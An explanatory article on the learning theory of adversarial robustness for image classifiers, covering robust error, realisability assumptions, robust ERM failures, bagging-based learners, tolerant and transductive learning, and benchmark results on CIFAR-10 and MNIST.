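# Why defences against adversarial examples can work when the theory's assumptions fail

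## Adversarial examples and the assumption of a perfectly robust classifier

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. The best-known cases are photographs. For example, a neural network that correctly labels a picture "horse" labels it "deer" after an attacker shifts its colours by amounts a person would hardly notice. Researchers found the effect more than a decade ago and have not eliminated it. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that networks are still far less robust than human vision.

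A defence is any change to a classifier's training or use that makes such attacks fail more often. The most studied is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the training images and trains the network to give the altered images their original labels. Other defences clean up an input before the classifier labels it, or try to detect tampering.

Many theorems about when a learner can find a robust classifier, and how many examples it needs, assume that the class of classifiers under study contains one that no permitted attack ever fools. No network trained so far on realistic photographs comes close to that. Some defences still do well in tests, including one derived from such a theorem, and their success needs explaining.

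### How researchers measure robustness

Most of the tests use two collections of small images. MNIST contains greyscale handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Each photograph is 32 pixels on a side and is stored as 3,072 numbers. The attacker's usual budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. It is 0.3 on MNIST, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is eight steps on the 256-step scale computers use to store colour.

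Both budgets use the maximum norm, which measures a change by the largest shift in any single number. So the attacker may alter all 3,072 numbers in a photograph, as long as none changes by more than eight steps. Both budgets go back at least to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), and that paper's version of adversarial training is still the usual starting point.

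Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change, so testers run an attack and count the images the classifier still gets right. The simplest attack computes how the network's error responds to each pixel and takes one full step in the direction that increases the error. A stronger one, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps, pulls the image back inside the budget after each, and may repeat the process from several random starting points. A better attack might still succeed on an image where these fail, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, as Salvatore and colleagues point out.

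A network's measured accuracy can fall substantially as the attacker puts in more effort, even when its weights stay fixed. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Their MNIST network's accuracy fell from 95.6% under the one-step attack to 89.3% under a hundred steps with twenty restarts.

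To make scores comparable, most researchers now use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. One network in their tests, at a budget of 4/255, had a robust accuracy of 89% against the weakest of the four attacks and 48% against the whole set. In late 2020, RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores defences with AutoAttack, listed four published defences that classified unaltered images well but had robust accuracies below 2%, hardly better than the 0% of an undefended network.

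AutoAttack tests only classifiers that have fixed weights and always give an answer. A tester has to build a new attack for a defence that retrains itself on the test images or may decline to answer, and the resulting score is only as trustworthy as that attack.

### The terms of the theorems

The theory replaces "small change" with a perturbation set. For each input x, U(x) contains everything the attacker may submit in its place, usually the ball of radius ε around x:

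U(x) = {z : ‖z − x‖ ≤ ε}.

The unaltered x belongs to U(x) too, since the attacker may choose to do nothing.

The robust error of a classifier h is the probability, over a fresh example x with correct label y, that some z in the perturbation set U(x) gives h(z) ≠ y. Robust accuracy is one minus the robust error. Because U(x) contains x itself, a mistake on a clean image also counts as a robust error.

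A hypothesis class H is the set of classifiers under consideration, such as every network you can get by setting the weights of a given architecture. Its VC dimension, d, measures its flexibility and is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, take the classifiers that split a line at some position and label everything to the left A and everything to the right B. They can give a single point either label, but with two points they can never label the left one B and the right one A, so d = 1. A more flexible class can fit more chance patterns in the training data, so the learner needs more examples to tell a good classifier from one that did well on the training data by luck.

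OPT(r) is the lowest robust error that any classifier in H reaches against changes of size r. A problem is realisable at radius r if OPT(r) = 0. Strictly, OPT(r) is an infimum, so it can be zero even if no classifier in H has zero robust error. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (Hanneke and Shaeiri, 2026) first explains its proof for the case where some classifier attains the infimum, and assuming this changes little. An agnostic theorem doesn't assume realisability, and guarantees a robust error not much worse than OPT(r), or than some multiple of it, whatever the value of OPT(r).

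OPT depends heavily on the radius. Suppose half of the examples sit at position 0 on a line with label A, the other half sit at position 1 with label B, and the classifiers are the cutting rules from above. If the attacker can move a point by up to 0.4, the A examples can reach anything up to 0.4 and the B examples anything from 0.6 upwards. A cut at 0.5 classifies them all correctly, so OPT(0.4) = 0. If the attacker can move a point by up to 0.6, both kinds of example can reach position 0.5. Whichever label the classifier gives there, half of the examples can be moved to a point where they are misclassified, so OPT(0.6) is one half.

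OPT(r) never falls as r grows. Every change available to an attacker at a small radius is also available at a larger one, so no classifier's robust error goes down, and neither does the lowest robust error in the class. For images, OPT(r) must eventually rise. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier has to give that grey picture some label, so it fails on every picture from the other classes. With ten equally common classes, the robust error is at least 90% for any class of classifiers.

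### One horse in four settings

So far, we have assumed that the classifier is fixed in advance and must always answer. Relaxing either condition changes what counts as a mistake, so theorems and scores from different settings can't be compared without knowing how their definitions of a mistake differ. *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares four settings. A CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse and an altered copy within the budget can illustrate the differences.

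In the usual inductive setting, the developer trains the classifier and freezes it. The attacker then looks for an altered copy that the frozen classifier gets wrong. If the perturbation set contains any such copy, the horse counts as an error, even if the classifier labels the original and nearly every other copy correctly.

A selective classifier may refuse to answer. It is still frozen, but on an altered photograph of a horse, both "horse" and a refusal are acceptable, and only a wrong label such as "deer" is an error. On the original photograph, a refusal is also an error, because otherwise a classifier could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a robust detector at distance ε can be turned into a similarly robust, though computationally inefficient, classifier at distance ε/2,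 even though refusing looks much easier than classifying.

In the transductive setting the order of moves changes. The attacker submits a whole batch of test images, with the altered horse somewhere among them, and the learner receives the batch, without labels, before it settles on its answers. It may train on those very images. Only the copy that the attacker actually submitted counts. If the learner labels that copy "horse", it has made no error, and it doesn't matter what it would have done with some other copy. The attacker has to commit to a batch without knowing which classifier will come out of it. (An attacker who knows the training method can still simulate it, and the serious attacks in this setting do so.)

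In the last setting, the learner receives the batch and may also refuse to label some of it. If the attacker altered a picture of a horse, both "horse" and a refusal count as correct, but if the picture is unaltered, only "horse" does. The attacker can alter a picture in the hope of a wrong label or leave it unaltered in the hope of a refusal, but can't do both to the same picture. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to prove guarantees for this combination, and they hold even when there is no limit on how much the attacker may change the test inputs.

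In symbols, with ⊥ for a refusal and z for the input that the attacker submits:

| Setting | Learner receives the test inputs first | An example (x, y) counts as an error if |
|---|---|---|
| Inductive | no | h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x) |
| With rejection | no | h(x) ≠ y, or h(z) is neither y nor ⊥ for some z in U(x) |
| Transductive | yes | h(z) ≠ y for the submitted z |
| With both | yes | z = x and h(z) ≠ y, or z ≠ x and h(z) is neither y nor ⊥ |

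Palumbo and colleagues compare robust accuracies across the four settings because each is the share of examples the classifier handles correctly. The comparison is partly fair, but 70% in the inductive setting means that the network gave the right label to 70% of the images under every attack tried, while 70% with rejection may include many altered images that got no label. Whether the second result is as good as the first depends on how much a refusal harms the user.

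### What the theorems assume and what networks do

In the realisable case, the inductive theorem assumes OPT(ε) = 0. The transductive theorem without refusal assumes OPT(2ε) = 0, which is stronger because OPT never decreases as the radius grows. The theorem for refusal alone assumes that some selective classifier makes no error at radius ε. For transduction and refusal together, Palumbo and colleagues assume only OPT(2ε/3) = 0, but their learner is then not guaranteed to produce an output.

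The proofs rely on the assumption that the class contains a perfectly robust classifier. The learner can then discard every candidate that makes even one robust mistake on the training data and be sure that at least one will remain. Without a perfect classifier, the same procedure may discard every candidate. Even when a perfect classifier exists, Hanneke and Shaeiri recount that for some classes and perturbation sets, picking a single remaining candidate can fail however much data the learner has. Their own learner instead takes a vote among many classifiers, each of which, in the realisable case, makes no robust mistake on a random part of the training data.

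Trained networks are far from perfectly robust. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reviewed the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models that RobustBench had catalogued at budget 8/255. Their mean robust accuracy was 53.44%. The best model had 75.28% robust accuracy and 93.6% accuracy on clean images. Smaller networks remain well below the best model's robust accuracy. A modest network in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reached 50.45% with a new form of adversarial training that takes little compute.

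One of the assumptions, that OPT(2ε) is zero, is false on MNIST for any class of classifiers. Twice the budget of 0.3 is 0.6, and a perturbation that large can turn every digit into the same grey square.

Agnostic theorems apply to such cases, but their guarantees may be weak. For transductive learners, Palumbo and colleagues list bounds of the form 2·OPT plus a term that shrinks with more data. If OPT at the relevant radius is a quarter, the bound is at least one half, which is no better than random guessing on a two-class problem.

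The theorems still hold, but they give no guarantee when their assumption fails. A defence based on them may work anyway. Palumbo and colleagues built one on theirs that retrains on the test batch and can refuse to classify an input, and they report a robust accuracy of 81.6% on CIFAR-10 at the full budget. They suggest this works because the guarantee only needs a model that is robust at points between the clean image and the attacked one, and such a model should be easier to find with typical data. They offer this as intuition and leave it to future research to determine when it holds.

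### Existence, data and training

"Easier to find" could mean several things. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why every known classifier was vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The last two both concern what training achieves, so counting them as one leaves three gaps between a theorem and a working network.

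One question is whether a perfectly robust classifier exists in the class, so that OPT(r) = 0. This depends on both the data and the class, and no network's score can settle it. Even if the best robust accuracy is 75%, OPT(8/255) could still be 0, because a perfect setting of the weights might exist that training has never reached. However, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, showed people the attacked images in a small study and estimated that about a tenth no longer fitted their original labels. This makes OPT(8/255) = 0 doubtful but doesn't rule it out, since a classifier could in principle still give those images their benchmark labels.

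Whether a robust classifier exists also depends on the class of models considered. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against a strong attack ended up giving every image the same label, though the same networks could learn to classify clean images accurately. Some choice of weights may make a larger network robust even when no choice would do so for a small one.

Even when a robust classifier exists, the training set may be too small to identify it. Bubeck and colleagues describe a case from Schmidt and others in which the data form two well-separated clouds of points in many dimensions. One training example is enough to learn to tell the clouds apart, but learning to do so robustly takes a number of examples that grows with the square root of the dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri have since proved that, in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning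 needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. The two results are compatible because ordinary learning already needs many examples in the worst case, but can need far fewer for a particular distribution. The problem persists in practice. If adversarial training goes on for too long, the robust loss on the training images keeps falling while robustness on new images gets worse.

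Most of the theorems also ignore the difficulty of training, since they let the learner search the whole class of classifiers, however long that takes. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task in which a simple linear rule classifies clean inputs well and a modest number of examples is enough to determine a robust classifier. Yet no efficient algorithm of a broad type (those that work from statistical averages over the data) can find a robust one. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) gives a more extreme example, in which an efficient robust classifier exists but any classifier that an efficient learner produces does no better than chance on altered inputs. These tasks are artificial, and photographs may be easier. But they show that adversarial training is not guaranteed to find a robust classifier, even when OPT(r) = 0 and there is plenty of data.

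The intuition that Palumbo and colleagues offer has two possible readings. The class of classifiers may contain one that is robust near the clean images but none that is robust further out, or it may contain both, with gradient descent reaching only the first. A high score for the defence is consistent with either reading, so distinguishing them requires evidence about the data and about what training does at smaller radii.

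## Guarantees for a fixed classifier, and what training achieves

The obvious way to learn a robust classifier is robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), which chooses the classifier in the class that makes the fewest robust errors on the training data. Adversarial training only approximates RERM, because nobody can check every allowed change to every image or search every setting of a network's weights. Without an attacker, choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors works about as well as any other method. The chosen classifier does nearly as well on new data as the best in the class, and the number of training examples needed grows in proportion to the VC dimension d.

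RERM does not, in general, do the same for robust error. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that every class with a finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, whatever the perturbation sets. For some classes, though, the learner must be improper, meaning that it may output a classifier from outside the class. RERM is proper, meaning that it always outputs a member of the class, so it fails on those classes, even if the class contains a perfectly robust classifier and the learner has unlimited data.

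### How RERM can fail

A small version of this artificial counterexample shows what goes wrong. It has three images with label A, far enough apart that their perturbation sets don't overlap. The class consists of three classifiers, each of which labels every point A except one, which it labels B. The first classifier's exception lies in the first image's perturbation set, the second's in the second image's, and the third's in the third image's. So each classifier is robust on two images and fails on one.

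Now suppose that only two of the three images occur, equally often, and that the learner gets one training example. The learner can rule out the classifier that fails on the image it saw. Of the other two classifiers, one is perfect and one fails on half of the data. The learner can't tell which is which from its training example, so it has to guess, and its expected robust error is a quarter.

With more data the learner would soon see both images. Montasser and colleagues therefore scale the example up to 3m images, of which only 2m occur, and use classifiers that each fail on exactly m of the 3m. For some choice of the 2m images, a proper learner with m examples again has an expected robust error of at least a quarter. They then merge the classes for every m into one, so proper learners fail at every sample size. The VC dimension of the merged class is still at most 1, mainly because no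 two classifiers share a secret point, which leaves few ways to label any pair of points. The VC dimension measures how freely a class can label fixed points, so it doesn't capture how freely a classifier's mistakes can be placed inside a ball.

In the example, a majority vote among the three classifiers is perfectly robust. At most one of them outputs B at any given point, so the vote outputs A everywhere. No proper learner can find this vote because it isn't a member of the class.

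It is unclear how far this applies to real networks. The perturbation sets in the counterexample are ordinary balls, but the classifiers are bizarre. *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) shows that RERM can also fail for ordinary linear classifiers whose boundaries pass within a set distance of the origin, but the perturbation sets in its counterexample consist of scattered pieces that no realistic attacker would face. For linear classifiers and balls of a fixed radius, RERM works and needs about as many examples as ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting class of neural networks behaves like the bad cases.

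Their own improper learner runs RERM on many small subsets of the training data and combines the results by boosting, in which each round concentrates on the points that earlier classifiers got wrong. The number of examples it needs grows roughly with d times d\*, the dual VC dimension. The dual VC dimension swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers. It is the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every possible pattern of labels occurs at some input. For the rules that cut a line and label the left side A and the right side B, d\* is 1, because no input gets A from the left-hand of two cuts and B from the right-hand one. But d\* can be as large as 2^(d+1) − 1, which is about two million for d = 20, so the 2019 bound is exponential in d in the worst case.

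### Voting among robustly trained classifiers

*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, August 2026) removed the exponential from the sample complexity, and Hanneke and Shaeiri published an independent proof in September. Both proofs use bagging, a heuristic from the 1990s that trains classifiers on many random parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

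Bagging helps because the classifiers vote, so the attacker has to fool half of them with a single altered image. One RERM classifier may have a weak spot near a large share of the images, however much data it trained on, but classifiers trained on different samples tend to have different weak spots. Montasser proves that, for a typical image, no altered copy fools more than a small share of the classifiers.

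Hanneke and Shaeiri's version has a short proof. Their learner runs RERM on all 2^n subsets of the n training examples and takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the class is perfectly robust, every RERM classifier is robustly correct on the examples it trained on.

To test the vote, we remove one example, build the vote from the rest, and check whether any allowed change to the removed example fools it. We do this for each example in turn and call the number of failures q. The claim is that q is at most 60d, however large n is.

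For each failure, fix one altered copy that fooled the vote. At least half of the classifiers that trained without that example get the copy wrong. Half of all subsets leave the example out, so at least a quarter of all 2^n classifiers get it wrong. This holds for each of the q copies, so the average classifier gets at least q/4 of them wrong. No classifier can get more than q wrong, and it follows that at least one in sixteen gets q/5 or more wrong. (If fewer did, the average would be below q/5 + (1/16)(4q/5) = q/4.)

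Such classifiers must be rare, however. A classifier that trained on an example gets its altered copy right, so one that gets q/5 copies wrong must have trained on a subset that leaves out all q/5 of the corresponding examples. For any particular set of q/5 examples, only a share 2^(−q/5) of subsets do that. And the class can't produce many different patterns of mistakes on q fixed points. By a standard result, Sauer's lemma, there are at most (eq/d)^d patterns once q is at least d, where e is about 2.718. Putting the two counts together gives

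1/16 ≤ (eq/d)^d · 2^(−q/5).

The right-hand side eventually shrinks exponentially as q grows, and the inequality fails once q reaches 60d.

A new example is in the same position as one that the learner left out, so the expected robust error of the vote is at most about 60d/n. Combining the votes from training sets of different lengths gives a bound of order d/n that holds with high probability. Neither bound depends on the perturbation sets, because once we fix one altered copy per failure, we only have to count the ways of labelling q points, and the VC dimension limits that number.

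Ordinary learning is the special case in which the attacker can change nothing. Its best possible worst-case rate is also of order d/n, so robustness increases the data needed in the worst case by at most a constant factor.

### When no classifier is perfect

Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem also covers the agnostic case. With high probability, and up to a constant factor on the last two terms, their learner's robust error is at most

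OPT(ε) + √(OPT(ε) · d/n) + d/n.

If OPT(ε) = 0, only the d/n term remains. Otherwise the excess over OPT(ε) is at most of order √(d/n), and it is smaller when OPT(ε) is small. For example, if d/n is 1/10,000 and OPT(ε) is 1/4, the two extra terms add up to about half a percentage point before multiplying by the constant. Montasser's agnostic bound is slightly weaker, because its extra term is of order √(d/n) · log n.

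The learner has to change slightly because RERM classifiers now make mistakes even on their own training data, and a simple majority vote is too crude. Hanneke and Shaeiri's learner instead records the share of classifiers that vote for each label, and uses held-out examples to choose the share at which to switch from one label to the other.

Montasser and colleagues proved an agnostic theorem in 2019, but it needed exponentially many examples. Now that fewer are needed, realisability matters much less for a fixed classifier. A developer who can't assume OPT(ε) = 0 gets a slower rate and a bound that includes OPT(ε), though without the factor of two that appears in the bounds for transductive learners. The guarantee is nearly as good as in the realisable case if OPT(ε) is 2%, but close to worthless if it is 40%, however much data there is.

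A vote among classifiers can also have a lower robust error than OPT(ε). If all three images in the small example above occur equally often, every classifier in the class fails on one of them, so OPT(ε) is a third, but the vote among the three classifiers makes no robust error. Neither theorem guarantees this, but a perfectly robust classifier can sometimes be built from a class that has no perfectly robust member.

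### The number of training runs

Voting over every subset of 50,000 images is infeasible, but both papers show that a random selection of subsets is enough. With about d\* subsets, the vote shares are close to their true values at every input simultaneously. The 2019 learner had to make on the order of n^d calls to RERM one after another, while the new learners can make their calls in parallel.

In general, a learner needs at least d\* calls to RERM. Montasser constructs classes with d\* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that makes at most d\* − 1 calls has a robust error above 20% with probability at least a third. More data doesn't help, because such classes exist for any number of training examples.

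The learner has access to the class only through the classifiers that RERM returns. In Montasser's construction, if there are fewer than d\* of these, there are two inputs that should get different labels but that every returned classifier labels alike. The perfectly robust classifier would label them differently, but RERM has probably not returned it. However the learner combines the classifiers it has, it can do little better than guess which input should get which label. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote among three classifiers is enough for an optimal learner.

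For many natural classes, d\* is far below its maximum. It is about d for linear classifiers and at most polynomial in d for networks of threshold units. That may still mean a lot of calls to RERM, since each call represents a complete run of adversarial training, which takes a lot of compute and only approximates RERM. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained networks would generalise better in practice.

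### Competing at a slightly larger radius

While the exponential bound stood, some theorists looked for an easier goal. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Tolerance*, proposed to judge the learner at radius ε but compare it with the best classifier at a slightly larger radius, (1+γ)ε. The guarantee then has the form

robust error at radius ε ≤ OPT((1+γ)ε) + a term that shrinks with more data.

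They did this because nobody knows exactly how large a change should leave the label unchanged. The budget of 8/255 is a convention, and someone who accepts it has little reason to object to using 8.8/255 as a standard.

This slack makes isolated weak spots harmless. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) gives the simplest learner that uses it. The learner runs RERM at the larger radius and then smooths the result, giving each input the label that the RERM classifier gives to most of the small ball of radius γε around it. If the smoothed classifier gets an altered image wrong, the RERM classifier must be wrong on at least half of the small ball around that image, and this ball lies entirely within (1+γ)ε of the clean image. Because the errors cover so much of the small ball, a finite set of well-placed points in the larger ball is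 enough to detect them. Since only finitely many points per example matter, RERM generalises as it does in ordinary learning. In the example with three classifiers, smoothing removes the secret points and leaves a classifier that always answers A.

The smoothed classifier may fall outside the class, and the 2025 paper proves that tolerant learning sometimes requires this. Even with Euclidean balls, there is a class of VC dimension 1 that no proper learner can learn tolerantly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a tolerant version of RERM is enough for classes in which every input lies inside some ball where the classifier gives every point the same label, a condition that rules out secret points.

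Tolerance also gave the first guarantee for a method practitioners already used. The method adds random noise to the training inputs, trains without any attack and smooths the result. Ashtiani and colleagues showed in 2022 that it works with tolerance and can fail without it. But the number of examples it needs grows exponentially with the input dimension.

Later tolerant learners did better. The bound for the 2025 learner grows roughly with d · p · log(1 + 1/γ), where p is the number of coordinates in the input. For a CIFAR-10 photograph p is 3,072, so with γ = 0.1 the bound is about 7,000 times what d alone would give. Montasser's theorem removes this factor and requires no tolerance. The tolerant learner is still simpler, because it calls RERM once rather than d\* times.

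In exchange, the guarantee compares the learner with OPT((1+γ)ε), which can be much larger than OPT(ε). In the earlier example with the A examples at 0 on a line and the B examples at 1, OPT(0.48) is zero, but with γ = 0.1 the radius becomes 0.528 and OPT rises to one half. The transductive theorem that compares the learner with OPT(2ε) involves the same sort of trade-off, with γ = 1.

### What the bounds give for a real network

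The bounds give no useful guarantee for the networks that people train. The VC dimension of a common type of network is at least roughly proportional to its number of weights, so suppose d is ten million for a network with ten million weights. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, d/n is 200, and Hanneke and Shaeiri's explicit version, 60d/n, is 12,000. An error rate can't exceed one, so every classifier satisfies both bounds. The second bound drops below one only with more than 600 million images. With 50,000 images, it guarantees a robust error below 25% only if d is at most 208.

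The looseness of these bounds has little to do with robustness. The bounds for ordinary learning are of the same order and also too loose to guarantee anything, yet networks classify new photographs very well. The theorems hold for every possible distribution of data, including ones much harder to learn than photographs. On photographs, ordinary training does far better than its worst case, but robust training may not beat its worst case by nearly as much.

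The best results for fixed classifiers suggest that training doesn't make them fully robust. The top network in RobustBench's catalogue in July 2026 has 75.28% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, so it still fails on about a quarter of the test images. In Bunzel's charts of individual models, robust accuracy ranges from 27% to 64% on CIFAR-10 and from 16% to 54% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

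We can't use the theorems to work out how much OPT(8/255), too little data and training that falls short of RERM each contribute to the top network's failures, because the theorems' term for the error due to limited data is far above one. Experiments give more information about these contributions.

### Robust overfitting and the need for data

When adversarial training goes on too long, the classifier becomes less robust on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter described this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020. Because of it, a developer does better to stop training early than to get as close to RERM as possible.

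This looks like the failure that Montasser and colleagues proved possible, and Montasser's 2026 paper draws the parallel between that theorem and the gap between training and test robustness. But in the counterexample, a proper learner stays bad however much data it gets, and that doesn't seem to happen with photographs. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained robust networks on fractions of the CIFAR-10 training set, with more passes over the smaller sets to keep total computation the same. Each doubling of the data added about five percentage points of robust accuracy, up to about 62% with all 50,000 images. Extra computation on the same images helped much less.

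Their measure differs from the one in RobustBench. They used networks whose output can never move further than the input does, so they could prove that no change below a certain size alters the label. This "certified" accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas accuracy under attack is an upper bound. They also allowed much smaller changes, with a Euclidean length of at most 36/255. Changing every number in a photograph by 8/255 produces a change about twelve times as long. The 62% therefore isn't comparable with the 75.28%, but the trend with more data is still informative.

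The networks fit the training images well. After 3,000 passes without data augmentation, one of them was provably robust on almost all of them at a Euclidean radius of 1, seven times the usual radius. It did much worse on test images at every radius. The architecture could also generalise when robustness wasn't the goal. It reached 93.2% accuracy on clean test images with one loss function, and 61.7% certified accuracy with another. In these experiments, neither a failure to minimise the robust training error nor a lack of capacity explains the poor results on new images. Prach and Lampert conclude that the amount of data is the main constraint.

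They also prove that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning, even when a perfect robust classifier exists. For 50,000 training examples, their construction uses inputs with 23 coordinates. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule determines the label from them. The last coordinate is tiny, and its sign is also the label. Learning to classify clean inputs is trivial, since the learner only has to read the last coordinate. But an attacker can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to apply the rule to the other 22. Those have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and the training set contains at most 50,000 of them. On average over all the rules, any learner's robust accuracy is below 51%.

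Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem doesn't contradict this. The number of examples in their bound depends on the VC dimension of a class that contains a robust classifier. A class that contains a robust classifier for every possible rule needs a VC dimension of at least 4.2 million, whereas a very small class is enough to classify the clean inputs. So robustness may require no extra data for a given class, but the developer may have to use a much larger class to get it.

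CIFAR-10 has a somewhat similar structure. Prach and Lampert split the photographs into 3,072 principal components, which are directions in the space of images ordered by how much the photographs vary along them. After they removed the first 512, only 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network still classified 85% of test images correctly. An attacker can easily make changes larger than the differences that remained. The first 16 components account for 72% of the variation, and a robust network could fit the training images from these alone. But even an ordinary network classified only 43% of test images correctly with them. When the images kept those 16 components and everything after the first 512, ordinary training reached 86% accuracy and robust training 35%. A robust network has to rely on large features, which are harder to generalise from.

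It is hard to tell how much data would be enough. At five points per doubling, going from 62% to 90% would take about 2.4 million images, but the gains must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, as they do in the MNIST experiments. Other researchers have added a million artificial images from a generative model to the CIFAR-10 training set. The best network of this provably robust kind that Prach and Lampert report was trained on such images and reached 78.1%, compared with the roughly 84% that five points per doubling would have given. It also depended indirectly on more data, because the team that trained it used a model trained on 940 million other images to help choose which artificial images to keep.

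## Learning with the test inputs in view

A transductive learner receives the altered test inputs before it answers and has to label only those. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Transductive Robust Learning Guarantees*, showed that a very simple learner can exploit this with a number of training examples roughly proportional to the VC dimension d. At the time, the best bound for a fixed classifier was exponential in d. The proof is also the starting point for the theorem behind the defence of Palumbo and colleagues.

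### The learner

The learner has n labelled training examples and a batch of n test inputs, each of which the attacker may have moved by up to ε. It keeps every classifier in the class that meets two requirements:

1. Around each training example, the classifier gives the correct label to every point within ε.
2. Around each test input as received, the classifier gives the same label to every point within ε. Any label will do, since the learner doesn't know the right one.

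It then picks any of the remaining classifiers and labels the batch with it.

The clean version of a test input lies somewhere within ε of the altered version. The learner doesn't know where, but a classifier that gives one label to the whole ball of radius ε around the altered version must give both versions the same label. If it does this for every test input, it makes exactly as many mistakes on the altered batch as it would have made on the clean one, and the problem becomes ordinary learning without an attacker.

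For a neural network, the practical counterpart is adversarial training on the training and test images together. The network has to classify the training images correctly even after small changes, and give each test image a label that small changes don't alter.

### Why the error is small

Drawing a training set and a clean test set separately is equivalent to drawing 2n examples and splitting them at random into two halves. Suppose a particular labelling of all 2n clean inputs contains s mistakes. The learner can choose this labelling only if all s mistakes fall in the test half, because the first requirement rules out any classifier that is wrong on a training example. The chance of that is at most 2^(−s).

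A class of VC dimension d can label 2n points in at most about (2n)^d ways. So the chance that any labelling with a share α or more of the test half wrong gets past the learner is at most

(2n)^d · 2^(−αn).

Setting this equal to a small failure probability δ and solving for α gives the theorem. If OPT(2ε) = 0, then with probability at least 1 − δ the share of the batch that the learner gets wrong is at most

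(d log 2n + log 1/δ) / n,

with logarithms to base 2. For d = 10, n = 10,000 and δ = 1%, this is 1.5%.

The attacker may know the training data, the clean test inputs, their labels and the learner's code. This knowledge doesn't help, because the argument relies on counting labellings of the clean inputs, which the attacker can't change. The learner still works if the attacker also moves the training inputs by up to ε, as long as their labels stay correct.

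The bound can also be much smaller than d suggests. A classifier that meets both requirements must give one label to the whole ball around each input, so it has fewer ways to label the data. Montasser and colleagues therefore prove the bound using, in place of d, a smaller dimension that counts only such labellings. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the class contains every possible classifier, and ε is 0.1. Then d is infinite, but the smaller dimension is 5, because at most five separate balls fit between 0 and 1.

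### Why the radius doubles

The argument so far assumes that at least one classifier meets both requirements. An altered input may lie ε away from the clean one, and the learner requires a constant label within ε of the altered input. This requirement can therefore extend to points 2ε from the clean input, in whatever direction the attacker chose. A classifier is sure to meet both requirements under every attack only if it correctly labels everything within 2ε of the clean inputs, so the theorem assumes OPT(2ε) = 0.

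The second requirement can make the learner fail on an easy problem. In the earlier example, with the A examples at 0 and the B examples at 1 on a line, a cut at 0.5 is perfectly robust when ε is 0.4. Suppose the attacker moves every A in the batch to 0.4 and every B to 0.6. To meet the second requirement, a cut must then give a single label to everything from 0 to 0.8, and a single label to everything from 0.2 to 1. No cut that is robust on the training data does this, so the learner has nothing to output. A learner that ignored the batch and used the cut at 0.5 would have made no mistakes. Montasser and colleagues point out that their learner can fail in this way even when d = 1 and OPT(ε) = 0.

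On other problems, every learner fails if it has to label every input. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, half of the clean inputs are at −1 and have one label, and the other half are at 1 and have the other label. The attacker can move each input by up to 1.5, and moves them all to 0. The learner then sees only zeros, and however it labels them, it gets half of them wrong on average. More training data would not help, because the attack has erased the only difference between the two groups.

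The examples differ in the gap between inputs with different labels. If two such inputs are no more than 2ε apart, an attacker can move them to the same point, where a learner can't classify both correctly and can only avoid an error by refusing to answer. A fixed classifier therefore needs a gap of more than 2ε. The transductive theorem needs a gap of more than 4ε, because inputs of both labels must have a correctly labelled ball of radius 2ε around them. The gap in the first example is 2.5ε, which is large enough for a fixed classifier but too small for the transductive theorem.

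### When no classifier meets both requirements

If OPT(2ε) is above zero, the learner has to settle for the least bad classifier. For each one it works out the share of training examples on which the first requirement fails and the share of test inputs on which the second fails. It then picks the classifier for which the larger of these two shares is smallest. With high probability, its error on the batch is at most

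2 · OPT(2ε) + a term of order √((d + log 1/δ) / n).

The factor of two appears because the learner can go wrong in two ways. Some classifier in the class mislabels at most about OPT(2ε) of the clean training inputs and has a label that varies over the ball for at most about OPT(2ε) of the batch, so the one the learner picks does too. Given enough data, it also mislabels at most about OPT(2ε) of the clean test inputs. The attacker may have changed its label on the inputs where the label varies over the ball, which adds up to about another OPT(2ε) of errors.

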